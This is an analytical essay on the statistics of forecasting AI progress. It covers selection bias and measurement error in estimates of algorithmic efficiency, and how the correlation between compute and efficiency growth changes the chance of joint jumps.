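Models released in the same year differ greatly in size, so AI researchers can compare small and large models of the same date. This gives them an advantage over someone studying the cost of a single product, because time and compute are less tightly correlated in their data. But developers choose how much compute to use, and their choice may depend on how good their algorithms are.

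Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this affects the 2024 estimate of roughly 3× a year by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their equation assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill adds a term for the differences between them. To keep the algebra simple, he considers only the amount of training data and ignores model size and irreducible loss:

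ln L = ln q − s · (ln D + g·t + ε)

As before, L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. The constant is q, and the exponent s determines how much more data helps. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is g. The new term, ε, is hidden quality, meaning how much better a developer's algorithms are than the average for that date. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it.

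Whether this matters depends on κ, the covariance between ln D and ε. It is positive if developers with unusually good algorithms also tend to use more data. Let h be the yearly growth of ln D, and V the variance of ln D around its time trend. Whitfill's result can then be rearranged as

estimated g + h = (g + h) · V / (V + κ)

A positive κ makes the fraction less than 1, so the estimate of progress is too low. A negative κ makes the estimate too high, as long as V + κ is positive. This is Whitfill's theorem that the bias has the opposite sign to the covariance.

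If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, a researcher will credit data with some of what the algorithms achieved and overestimate s. Growth in data will then seem to explain more of the fall in loss over the years, so the researcher will underestimate algorithmic progress. The bias is proportional to g + h, so the same degree of selection causes a larger bias when developers scale up quickly.

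Whitfill argues that the covariance could be positive or negative. Firms with the largest datasets tend to have strong engineering teams, who probably also know more about algorithms, which would make the covariance positive. But better algorithms can also reduce the need for scale, which would make it negative. If Anthropic could beat xAI's best model with much less data, and cared only about having the leading model, it would have no reason to use more. Export controls that push a developer such as DeepSeek towards efficient methods would also make the covariance negative.

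Which models enter the dataset may also matter. A small model often attracts attention because it demonstrates a new method, whereas a large one can be notable for its size alone. A dataset of notable models could therefore show a negative covariance even if none exists among all the models developers train.

#### How large the bias could be

Whitfill simulated the problem using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, about half of what that study found for data, and gave developers random differences in hidden quality. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

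The rearranged formula reproduces both results if datasets grew about 2.6× a year and κ was about a quarter of V in size, positive for one result and negative for the other. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously because they depend on how much developers differ in hidden quality, which he had to guess.

He also makes a rough comparison with the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, where the algorithms stayed the same and selection could not occur. In those experiments s was about 0.37, while the 2024 study's estimate was about 0.04. Researchers calculate g by dividing the yearly effect of time by s, so if s is nine times too small, the estimate of progress is about nine times too large.

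Whitfill calls this very much a first pass. The two estimates could differ for many reasons besides selection, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. The factor of nine also holds only if the estimated effect of time is correct, and selection would distort that estimate too.

Whitfill's formula suggests that selection can't explain the whole gap. If it did, the true value of g + h would be a ninth of the estimate. Since g is estimated at about 0.9, the true g would then be negative unless datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year, and they grew far faster. With datasets growing 2.6× a year, selection could make s too small by a factor of about two before the true g fell to zero, which would mean algorithms had not improved at all. Something else must account for the rest of the gap, and its effect on the estimate of algorithmic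 progress is unknown.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that developers' algorithms differ in quality and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference between developers as a month of progress would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year. Ho still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different methods of estimation agree on this. But their agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a bias.

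### Errors in estimated compute

Even if developers chose their compute at random, errors in measuring it would distort the apparent link between compute and efficiency. Analysts can't observe efficiency directly. They estimate it as the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. In the benchmark study's terms, with constants left out:

log A = capability/k − log C

Suppose an analyst's estimate of log C is too high by an error e. The estimate of log A is then too low by the same amount, because the analyst subtracts the error along with the compute. If e is unrelated to the true values, the covariance between the two estimates is

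Cov(log C + e, log A − e) = Cov(log C, log A) − Var(e)

Errors in compute therefore always push the measured covariance down, by exactly their variance. They also add noise to both series. For example, suppose compute and efficiency each depart from trend with a standard deviation of 0.2 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.6, and that the true correlation between these departures is 0.5:

| Typical error in compute | Measured correlation |
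|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| factor of 1.26 | 0.20 |
| factor of 1.41 | −0.04 |
| factor of 1.58 | −0.25 |
| factor of 2 | −0.54 |

An error of about 40% is enough to hide a substantial link, and larger errors make the link look negative. Errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 leaves a 4.6-fold range in chip time. If that is a 90% range, the typical error is a factor of about 1.6, and a measured correlation of −0.25 would be compatible with a true one of 0.5. An error shared by every model would not matter, because subtracting the trend removes it.

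Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce much bigger errors. Ho describes DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own compute would suggest that efficiency had improved about 33-fold, but DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and counting the compute for both models would remove the whole gain.

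The same errors affect Whitfill's regression. If the estimate of a dataset's size is too high, the model will perform worse than that estimate predicts, so the developer's hidden quality will seem too low. Random errors therefore act like a negative κ and make algorithmic progress look faster than it is.

An analyst who sets k too low, by contrast, counts some of the growth in compute as efficiency, which creates a positive link where none may exist. If Ho and colleagues' average k is right but the analyst uses their lower LLaMA 3.1 value, 40% of every unexpected rise in log C will appear as a rise in log A. A measured correlation near zero could therefore result from two large errors that cancel.

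### Evidence that could separate the inputs

#### Training experiments

The cleanest solution is for researchers to assign compute and algorithms themselves, as Whitfill recommends. Hidden quality then doesn't influence the amount of compute, so κ is zero by design. Researchers also know exactly how much compute they used.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments already do this at small scale, and larger ones would not be very expensive. Training six methods from different years at each of five levels of compute, from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP, would take about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP in total. That would cost about $1.5 million if 10²⁵ FLOP costs $22 million, as Denain and Wu's figures imply. Tuning each method properly could multiply the cost several times, and older methods may run inefficiently on modern chips, but a leading developer could still easily afford it. The case for scale-dependence now relies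 on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and the results would replace that extrapolation with measurements.

Such an experiment would show whether the gains from known methods grow with scale, but not whether more compute for experiments leads researchers to discover more methods. To test that, someone would have to vary the compute research teams receive and wait for their results.

#### Changes in chip supply

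If nobody runs the experiment, an instrument may partly replace it. Economists use this term for an outside change that affects one input without otherwise affecting the outcome. Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument when they studied how easily researchers can replace compute. Local wages affect what an AI company pays its staff, and they argue that these wages don't directly affect how AI research works. However, the study covers only four companies, so local wages vary little. An AI boom could also raise wages in a city such as San Francisco, and wages would then depend partly on what the companies were doing.

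An unexpected interruption in chip supply would be a better instrument for compute. Suppose a factory accident leaves one developer with 30% less compute than its competitors for two years, and its algorithms end up 10% less efficient than theirs. The elasticity of efficiency with respect to compute would be log(0.9)/log(0.7), or about 0.3.

The timing of the response would also help distinguish the explanations. If efficiency gains depend on scale, measured efficiency would fall as soon as the developer trained smaller models. If compute matters because it is used for experiments, the gap would open gradually, over years. If no gap opened, that would suggest that investment is the common cause.

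It is hard to tell from real chip shortages how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. A developer short of chips can copy methods that better-supplied competitors publish, which would hide any damage to its own research. It may also redirect its researchers towards saving compute, which could produce efficiency gains that would not have happened otherwise. Export controls have a further weakness as an instrument because companies can anticipate them and stockpile chips.

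The training pauses of 2026 are poor instruments too. OpenAI stopped some of its training because its models had become capable enough to cause harm, so the pauses resulted partly from algorithmic progress. They also interrupted research and training together, so any later slowdown can't be attributed to just one of the two.

#### Developers' own records

Developers already have much of the missing information. They usually test their methods in smaller runs before a large one, so they have a direct measure of the quality that outsiders can't see. If they published those results along with the compute for the final run, researchers could include that quality, ε, in the regression. Exact compute figures would also remove most of the error that distorts estimates of efficiency.

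Cunningham and colleagues list data they think AI companies could share. They ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, and for spending on experimental compute over time and by type of research. They would also like staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff. They found no public data on the inference compute that companies use in their own research. Total research spending would need its own price index, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages don't.

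These records would still reflect developers' choices about how to use their compute. A company might give more experimental compute to its most promising projects, which would succeed partly because they were promising. To measure the effect of compute, the company could assign some of it at random among projects that its managers rate about equally. A large developer runs enough experiments for this to produce useful results within months, without buying more chips.

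## How dependence changes the estimated chance of a joint jump

Until developers run such trials or publish their records, forecasters have to assume how strongly compute and algorithmic efficiency move together. The assumption hardly affects their forecast for a typical year, but it can change their estimate of the chance of an extreme year several-fold.

### Shared trends and shared surprises

Suppose training compute normally grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Let c and a be the deviations of compute growth and efficiency growth from those trends in a given year, measured in powers of ten. If compute grows 8× one year and efficiency grows 3×, then c = log₁₀ 8 − log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.20 and a = 0.

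If two separate coin tosses each year decided whether c and a were +0.2 or −0.2, compute and efficiency would both grow enormously over ten years, and a plot of one against the other on logarithmic axes would be close to a straight line. But knowing that compute grew faster than its trend in a given year would not help predict whether efficiency did too. A jump is a large value of c or a, so the chance of a joint jump depends on ρ, the correlation between these deviations, not on the correlation between the trends.

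The high correlation between training compute and algorithmic innovation that Ho and colleagues mention in their benchmark study therefore can't stand in for ρ.

Forecasters are also unsure about the trends themselves, and their published ranges often describe this uncertainty instead of yearly deviations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, starts from a rate of algorithmic progress of 0.4 powers of ten a year, with an 80% range of 0.244 to 0.775. Over ten years, that range implies total gains of 2.4 to 7.8 powers of ten. Independent yearly deviations with a standard deviation of 0.2 would produce an 80% range only 1.6 powers of ten wide over the same period.

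If a forecaster underestimates the growth rates of both compute and efficiency, both will exceed the forecast year after year, even if they grow steadily and neither jumps. A simulation therefore needs one correlation for errors in the estimated trends and another for yearly deviations from the trends, and only the second affects the estimated chance of a joint jump.

### The chance of a surge in effective compute

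On a logarithmic scale, the deviation of effective compute from its trend is c + a. The variance of that sum is

Var(c + a) = σc² + σa² + 2ρσcσa

Here σc and σa are the standard deviations of c and a. If ρ is positive, good years for compute tend to be good years for efficiency, and effective compute varies more. If ρ is negative, the deviations partly cancel.

*From AGI to ASI* warns that uncertainty about each factor compounds, so overall growth could be much faster or slower than expected. Under the formula, when two factors each have a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41σ if they vary independently and 2σ if they always move together.

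The effect on extreme years is larger. The table gives the chance that effective compute exceeds its trend by more than 3σ in a year, assuming that c and a follow a normal distribution:

| Assumed ρ | Standard deviation of the sum | Chance in a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00σ | 0.1% | about 740 years |
| 0 | 1.41σ | 1.7% | 59 years |
| 0.5 | 1.73σ | 4.2% | 24 years |
| 1 | 2.00σ | 6.7% | 15 years |

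If σ were 0.2 (an illustrative value), a 3σ deviation would be a factor of about four, so effective compute would grow 60× in a year instead of 15×.

By Ho and colleagues' average estimate of what compute contributes, quadrupling compute adds 0.23 to their capability score, which normally rises by 0.55 a year. Even a surge of this size would therefore bring only about five extra months of progress.

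The correlation ρ matters more for rarer events. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 makes a deviation above 2σ about 1.6 times as likely, one above 3σ about 2.5 times as likely, and one above 4σ about 4.5 times as likely. A rough value of ρ is therefore enough to forecast a reasonable range for next year, but estimating the chance of a dangerous surge requires a more accurate one.

The correlation ρ matters less if one series varies much more than the other. With equal standard deviations, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 increases the standard deviation of the sum by 22%. If efficiency's standard deviation is four times compute's, the increase is only 11%, because efficiency produces most of the variation.

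### A shared investment shock

A surge in effective compute doesn't have to be a joint jump, since a sufficiently large jump in one series is enough. To find the chance that both series jump, a forecaster needs a model of how they move together. The simplest is a one-factor model, in which each deviation has a shared part and a separate part:

c/σc = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · u

a/σa = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · v

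S is a shock to investment that affects both series, while u and v are shocks that each affect only one, such as a delayed chip for compute or a lucky discovery for efficiency. All three are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under these equations, the correlation between c and a is ρ.

A jump is a deviation above the series' 90th percentile, so each series jumps in one year out of ten on average. If ρ is 0.5 and investment is at its normal level (S = 0), each series has a 3.5% chance of jumping. Once S is known, the remaining shocks are independent, so the chance that both jump is 3.5% squared, or about 0.1%. In a boom year with S = 2, each series has a 57% chance of jumping, and the chance that both do is 33%. Averaged over all values of S, the chance of a joint jump is 3.2%, compared with 1% for independent series.

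| Assumed ρ | Two series jump together | Three series jump together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The third series could be the number of research staff, with the same correlation to each of the others. At a ρ of 0.5, a joint jump is about three times as likely as under independence for two series, and about sixteen times as likely for three. Multiplying the separate probabilities therefore underestimates the chance of a joint jump by a larger factor with each series added.

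With dependence, the chance that both series jump in the same year at least once in a decade is 28%, compared with 10% without it. For three series, the chance is 15%, compared with 1%. These figures assume that each year's shocks are independent of the previous year's, which may be wrong if investment booms last several years.

A positive correlation puts more jumps in the same years. The total number of jumps stays the same, because each series still jumps one year in ten. At a ρ of 0.5, the share of years in which at least one of two series jumps falls from 19% to 17%. If compute jumps, the estimated chance that efficiency jumps in the same year rises from 10% to 32%.

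Investment may affect some series more than others. Suppose it has a weight of 0.8 in compute and 0.4 in efficiency, in place of the two √ρ terms. The correlation between compute and efficiency is then the product of the weights, 0.32. If investment also has a weight of 0.6 in staff numbers, their correlation is 0.48 with compute and 0.24 with efficiency. Using a single ρ for all pairs is a simplification, and a forecaster with several series should consider how strongly the common cause affects each one.

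The same probabilities can arise without a common cause. Suppose an unexpected 1% rise in compute raises efficiency by 0.58%, and the rest of the variation in efficiency is as large as the variation in compute. This also gives a ρ of 0.5, so both series again jump in 3.2% of years. The choice between the two explanations doesn't change the estimated frequency of joint jumps, but it greatly changes the predicted effect of a deliberate limit on compute.

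#### Joint slumps

The one-factor model is symmetrical, so it raises the chance of a joint slump by as much as the chance of a joint jump. At a ρ of 0.5, both series fall below their 10th percentile in 3.2% of years instead of 1%. The share of years in which one series jumps while the other slumps falls from 2% to about 0.15%. Such years help keep growth in effective compute steady, because the jump in one input makes up for the slump in the other.

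Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason why software progress and training compute growth might slump together. If many innovations depend on scale, fast software progress may be hard without growing training compute, though the article calls this argument suggestive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also considers it plausible that growth in compute and research labour would slow together, because both have the same driver.

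In practice, slumps may be even more closely synchronised than jumps. New data centres take years to build, but a developer can stop training and experiments within a day. A shock that affects several inputs could therefore reduce them all in the same year, while a boom of the same size might take several years to raise them.

A higher ρ makes both jumps and slumps more likely, which leaves the median forecast unchanged but raises the mean. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so an unusually good decade adds far more than an unusually bad one takes away. With a σ of 0.2, the mean forecast for effective compute after ten years is about 2.9 times as high at a ρ of 0.5 as at zero. Forecasters who report means should therefore check the value of ρ in their simulations, even if they aren't interested in jumps.

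If the shared shock had heavier tails than a normal distribution, making extreme years more common, the estimated chance of a joint jump would rise further, especially for the rarest jumps.

### What is known about the correlation

Every value of ρ used here is an assumption. The leading studies of algorithmic progress don't estimate the correlation between yearly deviations in compute and efficiency, though an estimate may exist elsewhere. Whitfill varies a related correlation from −1 to 1, but he chose those values for a simulation. His correlation also compares developers at the same date, so it could be negative even if good years for compute were usually good years for algorithms across the industry.

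Some forecasting models imply a value of ρ without estimating it. Models that simulate each input separately set ρ to zero. In the main version of the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, only experimental compute affects the pace of algorithmic progress. If experimental and training compute stay in proportion, every lasting deviation in compute eventually produces a matching deviation in efficiency, and ρ is 1. The model can leave out lucky discoveries because it is meant to show what a compute slowdown would do, but its structure isn't evidence that ρ is high.

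The historical record is too short to estimate the correlation precisely. Twelve years of perfect data with a measured correlation of 0.5 would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.83. Across that range, the estimated frequency of two series jumping together runs from once in 140 years to once in 17. Ruling out a correlation below 0.3 with the same confidence would take about 70 years of such data. Real data would be less informative, because errors in estimated compute push the measured correlation down.

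Data from individual developers could provide more observations per year, but they wouldn't be independent. If an investment boom raises spending at five companies, an analyst has still observed only one boom. Company data would be more useful for measuring how strongly a shock to one company, such as a delayed data centre, affects that company's algorithms.

Without an estimate of ρ, forecasters can run their models with several values and report how much the answer changes. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 raises the yearly chance that two series jump together from 1% to 3.2%. If a decision would be the same at either probability, the forecaster doesn't need to know ρ more precisely. A decision that depends on three series jumping together is much more sensitive to ρ, because the same increase raises the yearly chance from 0.1% to 1.6%.

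### Lags between the series

A correlation within one year can miss a strong link that takes longer to appear. For example, an investment shock might raise efficiency in the same year, as developers hire researchers and buy data, but raise training compute only a year later. Investment could still account for half the variance of each series, as it does in the one-factor model at a ρ of 0.5.

If each year's shock is independent, the correlation between compute and efficiency within the same year is zero. An analyst who checked only that correlation in yearly data would conclude that the series are unrelated and put the chance of a joint jump at 1%. Comparing efficiency with the following year's compute would show a correlation of 0.5.

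The link also appears in totals over longer periods. Over three years, two of the three investment shocks affect both series within the period, and the correlation is 0.33. Over ten years, nine of the ten shocks do, and the correlation is 0.45. With a correlation of 0.33, both three-year totals exceed their 90th percentiles in 2.3% of periods, compared with 1% if the series were unrelated.

Short periods are better for estimating the risk that several inputs surge within months, and a lag between inputs does reduce that risk. Longer periods are better for planning five or ten years ahead, but they leave fewer observations, since twelve years of data contain only four separate three-year periods.

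Algorithmic research may respond to compute fairly quickly once developers have the chips. In the research equation used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the growth rate of efficiency moves towards its long-run value at a rate of roughly λ times the growth rate of experimental compute. The paper gives the half-life of this adjustment as "on the order of months". For example, if λ is 1 and experimental compute grows 3.3× a year, the half-life is about seven months, and a sudden increase in compute would produce about 70% of its eventual effect on efficiency within a year.

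Those seven months don't include the time to order and install chips beforehand, or to train and release a model afterwards. The paper acknowledges that it ignores the delays between obtaining compute, improving algorithms and deploying models. The response also slows when compute grows more slowly. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of experimental compute would double the half-life in this example to about fourteen months.

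### When scarcity makes the correlation negative

An unexpected shortage of compute may lead developers to put more effort into efficiency. If so, algorithms could improve unusually fast in years when compute grows little, making ρ negative. At a ρ of −0.5, both series would jump in fewer than one year in a thousand. Compute would slump while efficiency jumped in 3.2% of years, the same share in which both jump when ρ is +0.5.

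Better algorithms can also change the demand for compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that efficiency gains are likely to raise spending on compute, both after inflation and as a share of GDP. By contrast, many commentators suggested after DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models that developers would need fewer advanced chips.

Which side is right depends on how much more effective compute people want when it becomes cheaper. Demand for physical compute rises when demand for effective compute grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. Suppose efficiency unexpectedly doubles, halving the price of effective compute. If demand is proportional to price to the power −1.5, customers want 2.8 times as much effective compute. Each unit of physical compute now supplies twice as much, so developers need 1.4 times as much physical compute.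 If the power is −0.5, customers want only 1.4 times as much effective compute, and developers need 30% less physical compute.

Past experience favours Epoch's view, since spending on compute has grown quickly throughout a long period of improving algorithms. But a shared trend is weak evidence about how developers respond to surprises. If chip supply can't increase within the year, extra demand will raise the price of compute before it raises the amount, so the same-year correlation could be close to zero even if Epoch is right.

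Compute and efficiency could be strongly linked even if ρ were zero. Suppose investment booms push them in the same direction, chip shortages push them in opposite directions, and both effects are equally strong. The effects could cancel exactly in the historical average. With a weight of 0.6 for each kind of shock, the overall chance of a joint jump would be 1%. But it would be about 12% in a year when investment was two standard deviations above normal, so a forecaster who can see such a boom coming should use the higher figure.

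### The choice of reference algorithm

The value of ρ also depends on which reference algorithm an analyst uses to measure efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a tenfold increase in training compute raises the Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM by about 2.5×, but this relative gain gives no extra benefit to a developer that already uses Transformers.

Suppose new discoveries cause deviations in efficiency that are as large as those in compute but independent of them. If efficiency is measured against a current Transformer, ρ is zero and the two series jump together in 1% of years. Measuring it against an LSTM instead adds 0.39 times every deviation in compute to the efficiency series. This raises ρ to about 0.36 and the chance of a joint jump to 2.5%, even though the models, their training runs and their performance are identical in both cases.

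Applying the LSTM-based correlation to a forecast of efficiency relative to current Transformers introduces spurious dependence. The current Transformer is the better baseline for a forecast about future models. A little dependence might remain with that baseline, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs over dense Transformers also seems to grow with compute, but this alone would make ρ only about 0.1.

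Scale can also affect the size of a jump without affecting when it happens. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would improve efficiency 3× if researchers found it today but 100× if they found it later, when training runs were larger. If the gain grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's has, going from 3× to 100× would take about 8,000 times as much compute, or less than six years of growth at 5× a year. The discovery could come in any year, whether or not compute growth was unusually fast, so ρ might still be zero. But large efficiency jumps would become more common as compute grew, and a forecaster who assumed a constant σa would miss this.

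This possibility is a problem for plans to let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought discusses one such plan, *AI 2040*, under which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. If larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice, as Forethought expects, the plan would suppress small algorithmic gains more easily than large ones.

### Forecasts that already include the dependence

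Forecasters need to correct for ρ only when they simulate inputs separately and then combine them. A forecast based directly on past capability already includes whatever dependence existed in the past. If compute and algorithms often surged together, the capability data will show more variation from year to year.

Ho and colleagues forecast capability directly, without separate growth rates for compute and efficiency or an estimate of how the two are related. They extend the yearly rise in their capability score (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) for three more years, so that the score reaches about 4.4 in October 2028, and convert that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks.

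Correcting such a forecast for dependence would count the dependence twice. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of effective compute is 1.73σ. An analyst who measured yearly deviations in capability and converted them into effective compute would already get about 1.73σ, apart from noise in the benchmarks. Increasing this by 22% to allow for dependence would give 2.12σ. The estimated chance of a deviation above 3σ would be 7.9%, almost twice the correct 4.2%.

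An adjustment is reasonable if the forecaster expects the relationship to differ from the past. Ho and colleagues warn that their method doesn't account for what drives the trend, and that a slowdown in compute or the automation of AI research could change that trend. For example, if AI systems began doing research on the same chips that developers use for training, compute and efficiency might become more closely linked than they were in the data. The forecaster should then add only the expected change in dependence, since the data already reflect the old level.

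Counting one event twice because it appears in two series is a related mistake. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate of their capability score nearly doubled in 2024. METR's time horizons also grew faster that year, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four. Both measures are based on many of the same models, so one improvement in those models would appear in both and look like a joint jump. The two accelerations are therefore much weaker evidence of an unusual year than they would be if they came from unrelated series.

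Spending and training compute overlap in the same way, because training compute is spending on training multiplied by operations per dollar. Suppose yearly deviations in spending have a standard deviation of 0.2, and those in operations per dollar are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between spending and compute is then about 0.89, and both jump in about 7% of years. Most of these joint jumps would be a single rise in spending, recorded in both dollars and FLOP. Counting how many series jumped is useful only if the analyst first removes series that partly measure the same thing.
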